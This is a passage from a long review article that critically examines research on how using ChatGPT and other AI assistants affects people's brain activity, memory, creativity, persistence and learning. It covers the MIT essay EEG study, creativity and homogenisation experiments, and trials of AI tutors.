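According to the paper's abstract, brain connectivity "systematically scaled down" as people had more help. But in the direct comparison of the ChatGPT and search groups, total theta connectivity was higher with ChatGPT (0.920 against 0.826), and alpha was almost the same (0.891 and 0.901). The results are some evidence that connectivity differs between unaided writing and writing with ChatGPT, but they don't show a steady decline from no help to search to ChatGPT.

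Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They assume a medium-sized effect and aim for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, which is stricter than the more common target of 80 per cent. Even at 80 per cent, the study would need about 100 participants, nearly twice the number who took part. A small study can detect a very large effect, but it often misses modest ones, and those it does detect tend to look larger than they are.

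### Quotations, ownership and scores

After each session, an interviewer asked people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written and to say how much of the essay was their own.

| People out of 18 | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly: ChatGPT | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Quoted correctly: search | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly: unaided | 16 | 16 | 16 |
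| Claimed full ownership: ChatGPT | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed full ownership: search | 6 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership: unaided | 16 | 17 | 18 |

The first-session difference in quoting is far too large to be due to chance. It shrank once people knew the question was coming, and the third session's gap of four people could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to. In Grinschgl and colleagues' picture-copying experiments, expecting a test also helped people who had to offload.

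Quoting a sentence is also a narrow test of thinking. Stanković and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex, and one participant complained that long sentences were hard to memorise. The interviewers also asked people to summarise their main arguments, a better test of understanding, but according to the commentary the paper does not report the results.

People in the search group could quote their essays about as well as people without help. Stanković and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that handing over more of the work does more harm. But the result fits a narrower explanation, that people find it harder to remember sentences they didn't write. People who search the web usually still have to write their own sentences, while ChatGPT can supply them.

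The paper reports that ownership was lowest in the ChatGPT group. In the first session, though, fewer people claimed full ownership in the search group than in the ChatGPT group. Three ChatGPT users claimed no ownership, and nobody in the other groups did. Stanković and colleagues suggest that people who claimed less ownership may have been accurately reporting how much they wrote. But the paper describes the ChatGPT group's essays in the third session as mostly copied and pasted, with little editing, and 12 of the 18 writers still claimed full ownership. Some people may therefore claim credit for more of the work than they did.

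Two English teachers, who did not know about the groups, rated the essays from 0 to 5 on several qualities. According to the paper, the ChatGPT group did worse on "all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring", but the teachers' ratings were more mixed. The teachers called the obviously AI-written essays "soulless" and marked them lower for content and uniqueness, but higher for language, structure and accuracy.

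The results also varied by topic. In essays on whether people can have too many choices, the ChatGPT group got high marks for content and the unaided group got low ones. Most of the ChatGPT essays on whether fortunate people have a duty to help others scored below average for structure. Some of the topic comparisons involve only two to four essays per group, so they are weak evidence of which group wrote better.

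The essays in the ChatGPT group resembled one another more, which fits the homogenisation found in other studies. But when the researchers used Llama 4 to generate an essay from the same question, the ChatGPT group's essays were on average no more similar to it than unaided essays were. This comparison may partly reflect differences between Llama and ChatGPT.

### The fourth session

In the fourth session, everyone chose from the topics they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users now wrote without assistance, and their results are the study's main evidence for a lasting effect.

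Kosmyna and colleagues compared these people's connectivity with that of the unaided group in its three sessions. Their alpha-band connectivity was generally higher than in the unaided group's first session but lower than in its second and third. Their delta-band connectivity was about 45 per cent higher than in the unaided group's first session and matched its third. The researchers describe the alpha and beta results as under-engagement, and suggest that participants may have "grown accustomed to AI support".

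But this was the former ChatGPT users' first unaided essay in the study, and their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's had been during its first essay. That comparison is reasonable but not entirely fair, since the former ChatGPT users already knew the topic and the laboratory. The unaided group's alpha, theta and delta connectivity had also fallen between its second and third sessions, so it might have fallen further in a fourth. To find out, the researchers would have needed some participants to write unaided in all four sessions and return to an old topic in the last.

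People who first wrote unaided for three sessions showed the opposite pattern. When they then used ChatGPT, their total theta connectivity was 1.087, compared with 0.394, 0.260 and 0.132 in the ChatGPT group's three sessions. Their alpha, beta and delta totals were also higher. Kosmyna told Scientific American that "the timing might be important", and the result seems to favour writing unaided before using ChatGPT.

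A simpler explanation, which the paper also mentions, is that these people were using ChatGPT for the first time in the study, and a new tool takes more attention. The ChatGPT group's totals were also highest in its first session. Kosmyna and colleagues attribute the later fall to the brain becoming more efficient with practice, yet elsewhere they interpret low connectivity as shallow engagement. Connectivity alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

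The paper also contradicts itself about memory in this session. In the interview results, seven of the nine people now writing unaided quoted their essays correctly, compared with one of the nine now using ChatGPT. But according to the abstract, the people now using ChatGPT had "higher memory recall", and Stanković and colleagues found that the discussion section also reverses the quotation result.

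If the interview results are right, people's ability to quote their essays depends on the tool they are using at the time, and former ChatGPT users had no lasting problem with it. The interview results are more likely to be right than the account in the discussion section, in which the problem did last, because they include counts for each group and match what happened in the first session.

A question about the essay topics gave better evidence of a lasting effect. Only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three topics they had written about, while all nine people from the unaided group did. Even with so few people, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 on Fisher's exact test). It suggests that people remember less about work they did with ChatGPT, but not that they have become worse at writing. The former ChatGPT users' unaided essays got high marks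 from both the teachers and an AI judge, though having written on the same topic before may have helped.

The researchers also noticed that former ChatGPT users repeated phrases common in earlier ChatGPT essays. One example was "before speaking", in essays about whether people should think before they speak. Anyone might use that phrase when answering that question, so its reuse is weak evidence that ChatGPT had a lasting influence on their writing.

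### Cognitive debt

Kosmyna and colleagues call the delayed harm they suspect "cognitive debt". As The Decoder's *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns* summarizes the idea, people who outsource mental effort end up with weaker learning and critical thinking. The metaphor comes from software. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 to describe how releasing immature code saves time at first but can later slow work almost to a standstill.

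"Cognitive debt" would mean that using AI reduces effort now but harms thinking later. Most of the essay study covers what happens while people have help. Only the fourth session could show later harm, and it included just nine former ChatGPT users. Studies that test creativity and persistence after AI help ends offer better evidence on whether such harm exists.

Other researchers have since used the term "cognitive debt" for different things. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) defines it as the stock of AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, check or correct alone. Someone could build up a lot of this debt without losing any skill, by using AI to take on work beyond their abilities. Storey uses the term for a software team's loss of shared understanding of its own system.

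*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) stays closer to the original meaning. It describes a cycle in which students hand over work, become less able to do it alone, and then need more help. The paper suggests this cycle is possible, based on its findings on students' habits, but does not claim to have observed all of it.

### Later recordings

Two smaller studies recorded brain activity in other ways, and neither found a significant effect of AI. In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (Russell, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 20 people aged 18 to 25 did four kinds of task in Microsoft Word, once with the Copilot assistant, which ran on a version of GPT-4, and once without it. The tasks were answering reading questions, planning an event, writing a poem of 10 to 15 lines, and explaining why a favourite album or film mattered to them.

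The researchers used near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the forehead to estimate changes in blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. Active brain tissue needs more oxygen, so the method measures activity indirectly.

People reported less mental workload with Copilot on every task except the personal reflection, and the reduction was largest for the poem. Members of the research team rated the poems about equally good with and without Copilot. But Copilot did not significantly change prefrontal activity on any task, although Russell and colleagues had expected it to reduce activity on the reading questions.

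People may therefore feel that a poem took less effort without any detectable change in this part of the brain. But after exclusions, only about 14 people had usable brain data, so the study could easily have missed a real change. It did find more prefrontal activity during personal reflection than during reading or planning, but on only one of its four measures. The method doesn't measure connectivity, so the lack of a detectable change doesn't directly contradict the essay study.

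*An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (Khurana and Liew, 2026) tested 48 students aged 14 to 18 at a Texas high school. The students answered maths, writing and open-ended questions, some alone and some with GPT-5 Instant. The model acted as a tutor that gave hints, a collaborator that explained its approach and gave the answer, or a solver that gave a full solution without explaining it.

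The two researchers rated how the students started, worked through the problems and showed stress, and these ratings differed between the three modes. The EEG results did not differ significantly between the modes, nor did they show significant short-lived effects after the students stopped using AI.

This is weak evidence that AI has no effect on brain activity. The students wore a consumer headband with two active electrodes on the forehead, which can't measure connectivity across the whole head. They had about two minutes for each question, and all of them were high achievers who had used AI daily for at least two years.

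Khurana and Liew also cite research on design students in eastern China that linked AI tools to better creative performance and higher EEG-measured concentration. So recordings don't consistently show less engagement when people use AI, though the tasks and measures differ too much for a fair comparison.

The behavioural results of the essay study are more convincing than the neural ones. People who wrote with ChatGPT remembered much less of their text when they did not expect a test, and they seem to have remembered fewer of their topics later. The recordings probably picked up some difference between writing with ChatGPT and writing unaided, but they can't show that ChatGPT users were thinking less. The evidence that their brains remained less engaged afterwards is very weak.

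### The claim of brain damage

The study does not show that ChatGPT damages the brain. The researchers recorded electrical activity during 20-minute writing tasks and did not examine brain structure. Lower connectivity during a task is no more a sign of damage than a lower heart rate is in someone who takes a lift instead of the stairs. Scientific American reports that connectivity increased in former ChatGPT users when they wrote unaided, though not to the level of people who had written unaided from the start.

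Kosmyna told WBUR (2025) that the results do not mean "there was some brain rot or brain damage". In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists to avoid those terms, along with "dumb", "harm" and "brain scans".

But the paper's language probably encouraged the misreading. One of its subheadings is "Cognitive 'Deficiency'", and it links its results to "skill atrophy" in frequent AI users. The June preprint's abstract refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", although the study did not test learning directly. The project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calls for more research into "any potential changes in learning skills", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

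## Creativity tests after the assistant is removed

Only nine people who had previously used ChatGPT wrote unaided in Kosmyna and colleagues' fourth session, and the researchers mostly studied their brain activity. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tested creative performance in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. In two experiments, 1,100 people did short creative tasks, some of them with help from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and then did a similar task alone.

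According to the paper's abstract, help from a language model can boost creativity for a while but may hinder people when they later work alone. The detailed results show clear losses only among people GPT-4o had coached. People who had received ready-made ideas or answers later did about as well as people who had never had help.

### Lost gains and lost ability

People can score lower after AI is removed without having lost any ability. Suppose people score 50 out of 100 on a creativity test when they work alone and 65 when they use a language model. If they score 50 again without the model, they have only lost the gain it gave them, but if they score 45, they have become worse than they were before using it.

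People who use a model may also miss out on practice. Suppose everyone scores 50 at the start, and a comparison group that practises alone rises to 55 while the model's users still score 50 without it. The five-point gap would be the same if the comparison group had stayed at 50 and the users had dropped to 45. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they also test everyone without AI at the start. Kumar and colleagues did not, so a gap between their groups could mean either lost ability or missed practice.

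### Unusual uses for everyday objects

In the first experiment, 460 people took the Alternate Uses Test. They listed creative uses for three objects, chosen at random from a tyre, trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle, with two minutes for each object. One group had no help, and another saw seven uses written by GPT-4o, such as hanging a tyre from a tree as a swing.

The third group saw seven strategies, phrased as questions. GPT-4o based them on SCAMPER, a brainstorming method whose initials stand for substitute, combine, adapt, modify, put to another use, eliminate and reverse. One question was what might happen if parts of the tyre were removed or simplified. The researchers left out examples because they wanted people to find their own ideas.

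Everyone next played the video game Snake for a minute and then, working alone, listed uses for a new object. A version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5. For these five objects, its scores correlated closely with people's (r > 0.88).

| Compared with people who had no help | Ready-made ideas | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Originality with help | No significant difference | No significant difference |
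| Originality alone afterwards | No significant difference (p = 1.000) | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| Variety of each person's ideas with help | No significant difference (p = 1.000) | Lower (p = 0.041) |
| Variety of each person's ideas alone afterwards | No significant difference (p = 0.747) | Lower (p = 0.017) |

(A p-value of 1.000 doesn't mean that two groups scored exactly the same. The researchers used a correction that multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and stops at 1.)

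Neither kind of help made people more original while they had it, so the short-term boost described in the abstract did not occur in this experiment. GPT-4o's ideas scored 3.25 on average, nearly half a point more than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. People could have copied all seven of the model's ideas for each object, but they submitted only about five ideas. They may not have recognised that the model's ideas were better, or may have preferred to think of their own.

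The strategies group submitted fewer ideas than the unaided group during the assisted rounds (p = 0.011), perhaps because reading and applying the questions took time. In the final round, the strategies group's ideas were less original and less varied, but the three groups did not differ significantly in the number of ideas (p = 0.566).

These results don't establish that strategies do more harm than ready-made ideas, because the two groups' originality did not differ significantly in the final round (p = 0.126). The experiment had a 70 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect, so it could have missed a smaller loss from ready-made ideas. But the results show no sign that coaching protected people, although its supporters would expect it to.

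### Why strategies might narrow later ideas

Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who apply the same strategies to different objects end up with similar ideas. For example, someone who has considered what could be removed from a tyre, a shoe and a table may first think of cutting the top off a bottle, and then list a plant pot, a pencil holder and a scoop. Consistent with this, the strategies group's final ideas were more similar to their own earlier ones than the unaided group's were to theirs, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

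SIAM, the theory that what people retrieve from memory depends on what they are already thinking about, could explain why strategies carried over but ready-made ideas did not. A question about removing parts applies to any object, so someone who has just used it three times is likely to use it again, whereas an idea for a tyre swing is of little use to someone thinking about a bottle.

Kumar and colleagues also suggest that people had not absorbed the strategies well enough to use them alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who forgot the strategies should have done as well as people who never saw them. They might have done worse because they were tired from answering seven timed questions, or because they missed the practice that the unaided group got. The researchers acknowledge that tiredness may have played a part.

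It is also unclear whether the loss had anything to do with AI, because no group received the same seven questions on paper. The problem may be SCAMPER itself, or trying to learn it in six minutes.

### The Remote Associates Test

The second experiment tested convergent thinking, which means narrowing many possibilities down to one answer. The 640 participants took the Remote Associates Test, in which they saw three words and had to find a fourth that forms a common word or phrase with each. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book" ("bookshelf", "logbook", "bookworm"). Each problem has one correct answer, so researchers can score the test without judging originality.

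People had a minute for each of three problems. One group worked alone, another saw GPT-4o's answer, and a third got guidance that listed five associations for each word and encouraged them to look for a connection, but did not give the solution. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute and attempted two more problems alone.

People who saw the answers did best on the first three problems. On the last two, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who had never had help (p = 0.682). Their earlier advantage had disappeared, but there was no clear sign that their ability had declined.

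On the last two problems, the accuracy of people who had received guidance was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of the unaided group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6, p = 0.005). They also did worse than people who had seen the answers, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

The evidence is probably a little weaker than the p-value suggests. The analysis has 1,256 degrees of freedom, too many for 640 people, so it apparently counted each person's two answers as independent, although someone who is good at these puzzles is more likely to get both right. The gap would still be significant unless the correlation between the two answers was close to 0.8, which is unlikely for two right-or-wrong puzzles.

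Kumar and colleagues suggest that the guidance gave people too much information and disrupted the sudden insight through which people often solve such problems. The guidance may also have been poor. The paper prints three examples, and in two of them GPT-4o's lists don't include the answer. For "dream", "light" and "break", the answer is "day", but GPT-4o offered words such as "nightmare", "candle" and "fracture". Most of its suggestions were related in meaning to the given word, but the test requires words that combine with it, so people who followed this guidance may have practised the wrong kind of search.

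If so, the result is better evidence about this particular coach than about coaching in general. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Students with unrestricted help later did worse alone than students who had never had AI, but coaching from a tutor designed to support their learning largely prevented this harm.

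### Short rounds and fixed advice

Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study couldn't ask GPT-4o anything. They saw a fixed text five seconds into each round, whereas chatbot users can reject a suggestion, ask what a question means or request a different approach. A coach that responded to people's attempts might have taught them more, or made them more dependent.

The rounds also lasted only two minutes, which may be too little time to read seven questions, apply them and get past the obvious ideas. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) compared people to AI on the same two kinds of test and found that people benefited from more time and from instructions.

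Participants played Snake for only a minute between the assisted rounds and the test, so the experiments can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. Participants may still have had a strategy in mind, or they may have been tired, and either effect could have worn off within hours. Kumar and colleagues expect months of use at work to have larger effects than a few minutes in an experiment. That is possible, but people might also learn to apply the strategies well with months of practice.

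### Seven days with ChatGPT

In a smaller but much longer experiment, 61 college students did creative tasks in a laboratory on seven days and took another test about a month later. The study dates from around the start of 2024, so the students used a version of ChatGPT far weaker than current models.

On each of the seven days, the students listed unusual uses for an object and solved a harder problem, such as devising new features for a company's product. Everyone worked alone on day 1. From day 2 to day 6, one group used ChatGPT and the control group continued alone. On day 7 both groups worked without ChatGPT, and on day 30 they repeated the unusual-uses task, again without it.

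ChatGPT improved the students' work on each of the five days they had it, but most of the improvement disappeared when they lost access. On day 6, ChatGPT users' solutions to the harder problem scored 0.81 points higher than the control group's for novelty and 1.21 points higher for likely market success. On day 7, without ChatGPT, the differences were 0.52 and 0.29, and neither was statistically significant.

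The researchers call this a return to baseline. They also warn that relying on ChatGPT could erode people's skills, but their results show no sign of that. On day 7, without ChatGPT, its former users still scored slightly higher than the control group on all five ratings of their solutions, and their lead in usefulness was statistically significant (p = 0.021). Their unusual uses also appear to have been slightly more novel than the control group's on day 7 (p = 0.053) and day 30 (p = 0.038). With 61 students and so many comparisons, these small leads could easily be due to chance, but a loss of ability should have put the former users behind.

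As the blogger birolbaskan points out in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, the study does not show that using ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming permanently damages creativity. birolbaskan recounts that the study went viral with the claim that anyone who had recently used ChatGPT in these ways may have suffered such damage.

### Similar ideas a month later

The study did find one effect that outlasted the help. The researchers measured how similar the students' ideas were in meaning, using embeddings, and how much text they had in common, by counting matching strings of more than two characters. These are the results for unusual uses, with days 2 to 6 averaged:

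| Day | Similarity, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Shared strings, control group | Shared strings, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ChatGPT) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| 2–6 (one group used ChatGPT) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 3.15 | 7.59 |
| 7 (no ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| 30 (no ChatGPT) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 1.45 | 2.34 |

The two groups' ideas were about equally similar at the start, so the later gap in similarity is unlikely to come from differences between the students. Most of the homogenisation disappeared once ChatGPT was removed. The gap averaged 0.13 while one group had ChatGPT, then fell to 0.03 on day 7 and was 0.06 on day 30.

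The gap was larger after a month than after a day, which is odd because a lingering influence should fade. The objects may have differed in how many obvious uses they had, or the former ChatGPT users may have kept using it in their own time. The reported significance (p ≤ 0.001 on day 30) may also be too strong, because each idea belongs to many pairs, and a test that treats the pairs as independent will make a small gap look more certain than it is.

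A third measure was the area that each group's ideas covered on a two-dimensional map. On day 7 the area was 0.22 for both groups, but on day 30 it was smaller for former ChatGPT users (0.15) than for the other group (0.23).

The students may have kept using ChatGPT's ideas, or only its way of phrasing them. The shared strings suggest that phrasing was at least part of what they kept. Rephrasing all the ideas before comparing them, as Terwiesch and colleagues did, would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

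Kumar and colleagues also found homogenisation after the help ended, but only in the group that had seen strategies, not the one that had seen ready-made ideas. They repeatedly drew seven ideas at random from each group and measured how much those ideas differed. In the final round, the strategies group's ideas were more alike than the unaided group's. One reason may be that everyone in the strategies group had learned the same seven-part method, SCAMPER. A class that learned it from a human teacher might also produce similar ideas.

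Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either study. The closest work is de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026). *Does generative AI make us think alike?* reviews 19 experiments and finds that AI had a small homogenising effect overall. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as d = 0.334. Some of the experiments gave people new creative tasks after they had used AI, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that their ideas still tended to be more alike. But few experiments did this, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary. They also stress that their findings do not show that AI reduces creativity.

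### Confidence, practice and skill

People may feel less creative after using AI without being any less able. In Kumar and colleagues' word experiment, everyone rated their creativity lower at the end than at the start, but the drop was more than twice as large after guidance as after unaided work. *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration* reports that people were less confident about using creativity to solve problems after creating something with AI (d = 0.65), while a control group's confidence did not change significantly. Lower confidence could still matter if it makes people turn to a model sooner.

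*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) discusses a survey by Subramanya and colleagues in which knowledge workers who depended more on AI were more likely to believe that their skills had declined. The survey did not test their skills over time.

Experiments on other kinds of work have had mixed results after AI is removed. In a randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people used an AI assistant to find the root cause of a problem, then answered questions about the task without it. Former AI users did no worse than people who had never had the assistant, and those with less education did slightly better (by 0.171 standard deviations). But the questions covered the problem they had just worked on, so they may have remembered what the assistant told them without getting better at solving problems. *AI Assistance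 Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by contrast, reports that people solved fewer new reading problems alone after practising with AI.

The most likely example of a real loss of skill comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at several hospitals who look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study had no randomly assigned control group, so something else that changed over the same period may explain the drop. But these doctors already had the skill and used AI in their daily work, so in some ways they are a better guide to the risk for a professional writer or designer than volunteers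 in an experiment with seven questions about a tyre.

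## Persistence and problem solving after the assistant is removed

People may give up sooner once AI help is removed, even if they have lost no skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which Grace Liu and colleagues released in April 2026, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the US. Some participants solved problems with an AI assistant, then lost access to it and tried three more alone. The others worked alone throughout.

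The assistant was GPT-5, in a panel beside each problem. In the two experiments on fractions, it had every solution in advance, so people could type "answer?" and get the right one immediately. A stronger model would hardly have changed the help they got in those experiments. Everyone could skip any problem, and the researchers measured persistence by the skip rate. Pay did not depend on the number of correct answers.

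### Fractions and reading questions

In the first fraction experiment, 354 people tried 15 problems in about 13 minutes, and the AI group could use GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. The second experiment had 667 participants and took about 15 minutes. Everyone solved three easy fraction problems alone as a pretest, and the AI group could then use GPT-5 for 11 more problems.

In the third experiment, 201 people answered SAT practice reading questions, again in about 13 minutes. Each question paired two short texts that disagreed, for example on whether esports are sports, and asked how the second author would respond to the first. After one pretest question, the AI group could use GPT-5 for five questions.

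These are the results for the last three problems, which everyone did alone:

| Experiment | Earlier help | Solved | Skipped | Solved, as a share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions | GPT-5 | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| First fractions | None | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Second fractions | GPT-5 | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Second fractions | None | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading | GPT-5 | 76% | 8% | 83% |
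| Reading | None | 89% | 1% | 90% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because a skipped problem counted as unsolved.)

The first fraction experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with GPT-5 could reach three by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost 3 per cent of its members and the control group 26 per cent, or 43 people. If those 43 people would have solved one in ten of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's average from 74 to 57 per cent, the same as the AI group's.

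In the second fraction experiment, the researchers based these exclusions on the pretest instead, and each group lost about 12 per cent of its participants. The gap in solve rates shrank to six points but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), while the gap in skip rates was not significant (p = 0.239). So the largest of the three experiments shows that former AI users did worse alone, but not that they were less persistent.

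The reading experiment is better evidence on persistence. Someone who can't work out a fraction has little reason to type in a guess, so a skip may reflect ability as much as effort. But anyone can guess among four options, and the researchers also counted answers that took under five seconds as skips. The AI group skipped more questions (p = 0.008), though the counts were small, with about 20 skips in the AI group and two or three in the other. The difference remained significant when the researchers left out the two AI users with the lowest scores (p = 0.019).

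### Answers and hints

After the second fraction experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used GPT-5. The last column of this table shows the change in their solve rate, in percentage points, from the pretest to the final problems, which were mostly harder.

| Use of GPT-5 | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change since pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 |
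| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 |
| Control group, no access | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 |

People who asked GPT-5 for answers later solved fewer problems than people who asked for hints (p = 0.025) and skipped more (p = 0.019), although the groups had not differed significantly on the pretest. People chose how to use GPT-5, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. Those who ignored it did 12 points better than the control group, even though both had worked without AI, probably because they were more motivated or more skilled in some way that the pretest's three easy fraction problems did not measure.

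The random assignment gives a rough check on this. If access to GPT-5 harmed only the 61 per cent who used it for answers, the six-point gap between the full groups implies a loss of about ten points for each of them:

6 / 0.61 ≈ 10

The calculated figure is close to the 12-point gap between the answer seekers and the control group, so differences in motivation may account for little of that gap. The calculation assumes that asking for hints had no effect, which the experiment can't establish.

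### Effort expectations and rival explanations

Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how much effort people expect a problem to need. After GPT-5 has solved several fraction problems in seconds, two minutes with pen and paper may feel unreasonably long, which would make people more inclined to skip the problem or, if the assistant is still there, to ask it again. The researchers also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem alone don't find out what they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved. The paper reports no measurements of expected effort or confidence, so both explanations are guesses.

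Less practice could explain much of the fraction results without any change in expectations. The control group had to work out 11 or 12 fractions, while the AI group could copy the answers. Everyone had already seen the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, during practice, and the second contained the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. If practice explains the gap, it should be largest on the repeated problem and smallest on the third, a simple division, but the main analysis averages all three.

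The reading experiment fits the practice explanation less well. People with GPT-5 missed practice on only five questions, on unrelated topics, yet their later solve rate was 13 percentage points lower. The control group may still have become familiar with the format, however. Grace Liu stressed practice when she told Live Science, for *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*, that she was concerned about losing "the productive struggle that builds skill over time".

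People may also have been annoyed at losing GPT-5, which disappeared without warning, although the instructions had mentioned that it would not be available for some problems. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also removed a side panel from the control group before the test. But that panel held only general reading tips or worked examples that people had already seen, and few people would miss those much.

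The people who used GPT-5 for hints are a better comparison, because they lost the same assistant and then did about as well as the control group. Annoyance at losing the assistant therefore seems an unlikely explanation, unless it mainly affects people who relied on the assistant for answers. A test the next day would help rule out annoyance, but everyone took the test immediately.

Both groups received a flat fee, so low stakes alone can't explain the gap, though they may have widened it. Someone who earns nothing extra for a correct answer works mainly out of interest or a sense of duty, and getting a series of answers from the assistant could weaken both. An experiment could test this by paying half of each group for correct answers, but none of these three did.

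### Logic puzzles with a price on help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the harm comes from using AI at all or from letting it replace one's own reasoning. The 124 participants, all US adults with degrees, used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then with or without help for 20 minutes, then alone again for about eight minutes. Each correct puzzle earned them 15 cents at first and 18 cents in the final phase.

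The assistant was a simulation that never made mistakes, not a language model. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. One group lost 0.1 points per request, another lost 0.18, and a third had no assistant. People who lost 0.1 points made about twice as many requests as people who lost 0.18 (6.7 against 3.3), though the difference was statistically weak.

Once the assistant was gone, all three groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.91). But people who had received cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help and 87 for those who had received expensive help. This fits a lack of practice better than a reduced willingness to put in effort, which should have made them give up earlier or make more mistakes. The bonus may also have kept them going.

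Wu and colleagues then looked at "solo share", the proportion of time on a puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help. Someone who takes two minutes and asks after 90 seconds has a solo share of 0.75, and someone who never asks has a solo share of 1. The researchers estimated each person's improvement from their accuracy and speed before and after the assisted phase, using this model:

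expected improvement = α₀ + α₁ × initial ability + α₂ × solo share

People with a higher solo share improved more (α₂ = 0.125; 95 per cent credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, 0.002 to 0.246). When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient was almost zero. They concluded that independent reasoning matters more than how often people ask for help.

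That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The interval for the number of requests runs from −0.122 to 0.124, so frequent requests could do nearly as much harm as the estimated benefit of solo share. Of the 82 people with access to the assistant, 33 never used it, so only 49 provide evidence on whether early or frequent requests matter. People also chose their own solo share. Those who found the puzzles hard may have both asked early and improved little for that reason, and a brief test of initial ability would only partly correct for this. When the model also included the price of help, the interval for solo share extended below zero.

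A stronger test would randomly require some people to work alone before they could ask for help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. But students who had to read alone before using the tutor scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those who could use it throughout. So working alone before getting AI help isn't always better, at least when the AI explains material that students are trying to learn.

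### AI tutors in schools and universities

Randomised trials of AI tutors in real courses have also had mixed results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a test of the company's own product, found that students' results in Sierra Leone rose by 0.26 standard deviations when teachers used Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in 18 Tennessee middle schools from a practice site with an AI tutor that coached students instead of giving answers, but practice on the site without AI had produced similar gains. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues) found that access to a tutor based on GPT-4o lowered grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations when comparing sections of the same course. The estimated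 drop across all courses was 0.29, but this was less certain.

The university result is hard to attribute to the tutor because only 15 per cent of students used it, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. If the tutor affected only those students, their grades would have had to fall by almost two standard deviations to lower the average across all courses by 0.29, which is implausible. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a similar objection and notes that most instructors left the tutor in a mode that gave direct answers. A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), found that students learned more with AI tools that their own instructors had designed.

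### Relevance to creative work

None of these tasks is creative work. The fractions, puzzles and reading questions each have one correct answer. A novelist or designer has to decide when to stop, and persistence affects how long they look for ideas after the obvious ones and how often they revise. If quick answers lower the effort people expect to make, a writer might settle for an early idea. A skip rate would not measure this, because the writer would still hand something in.

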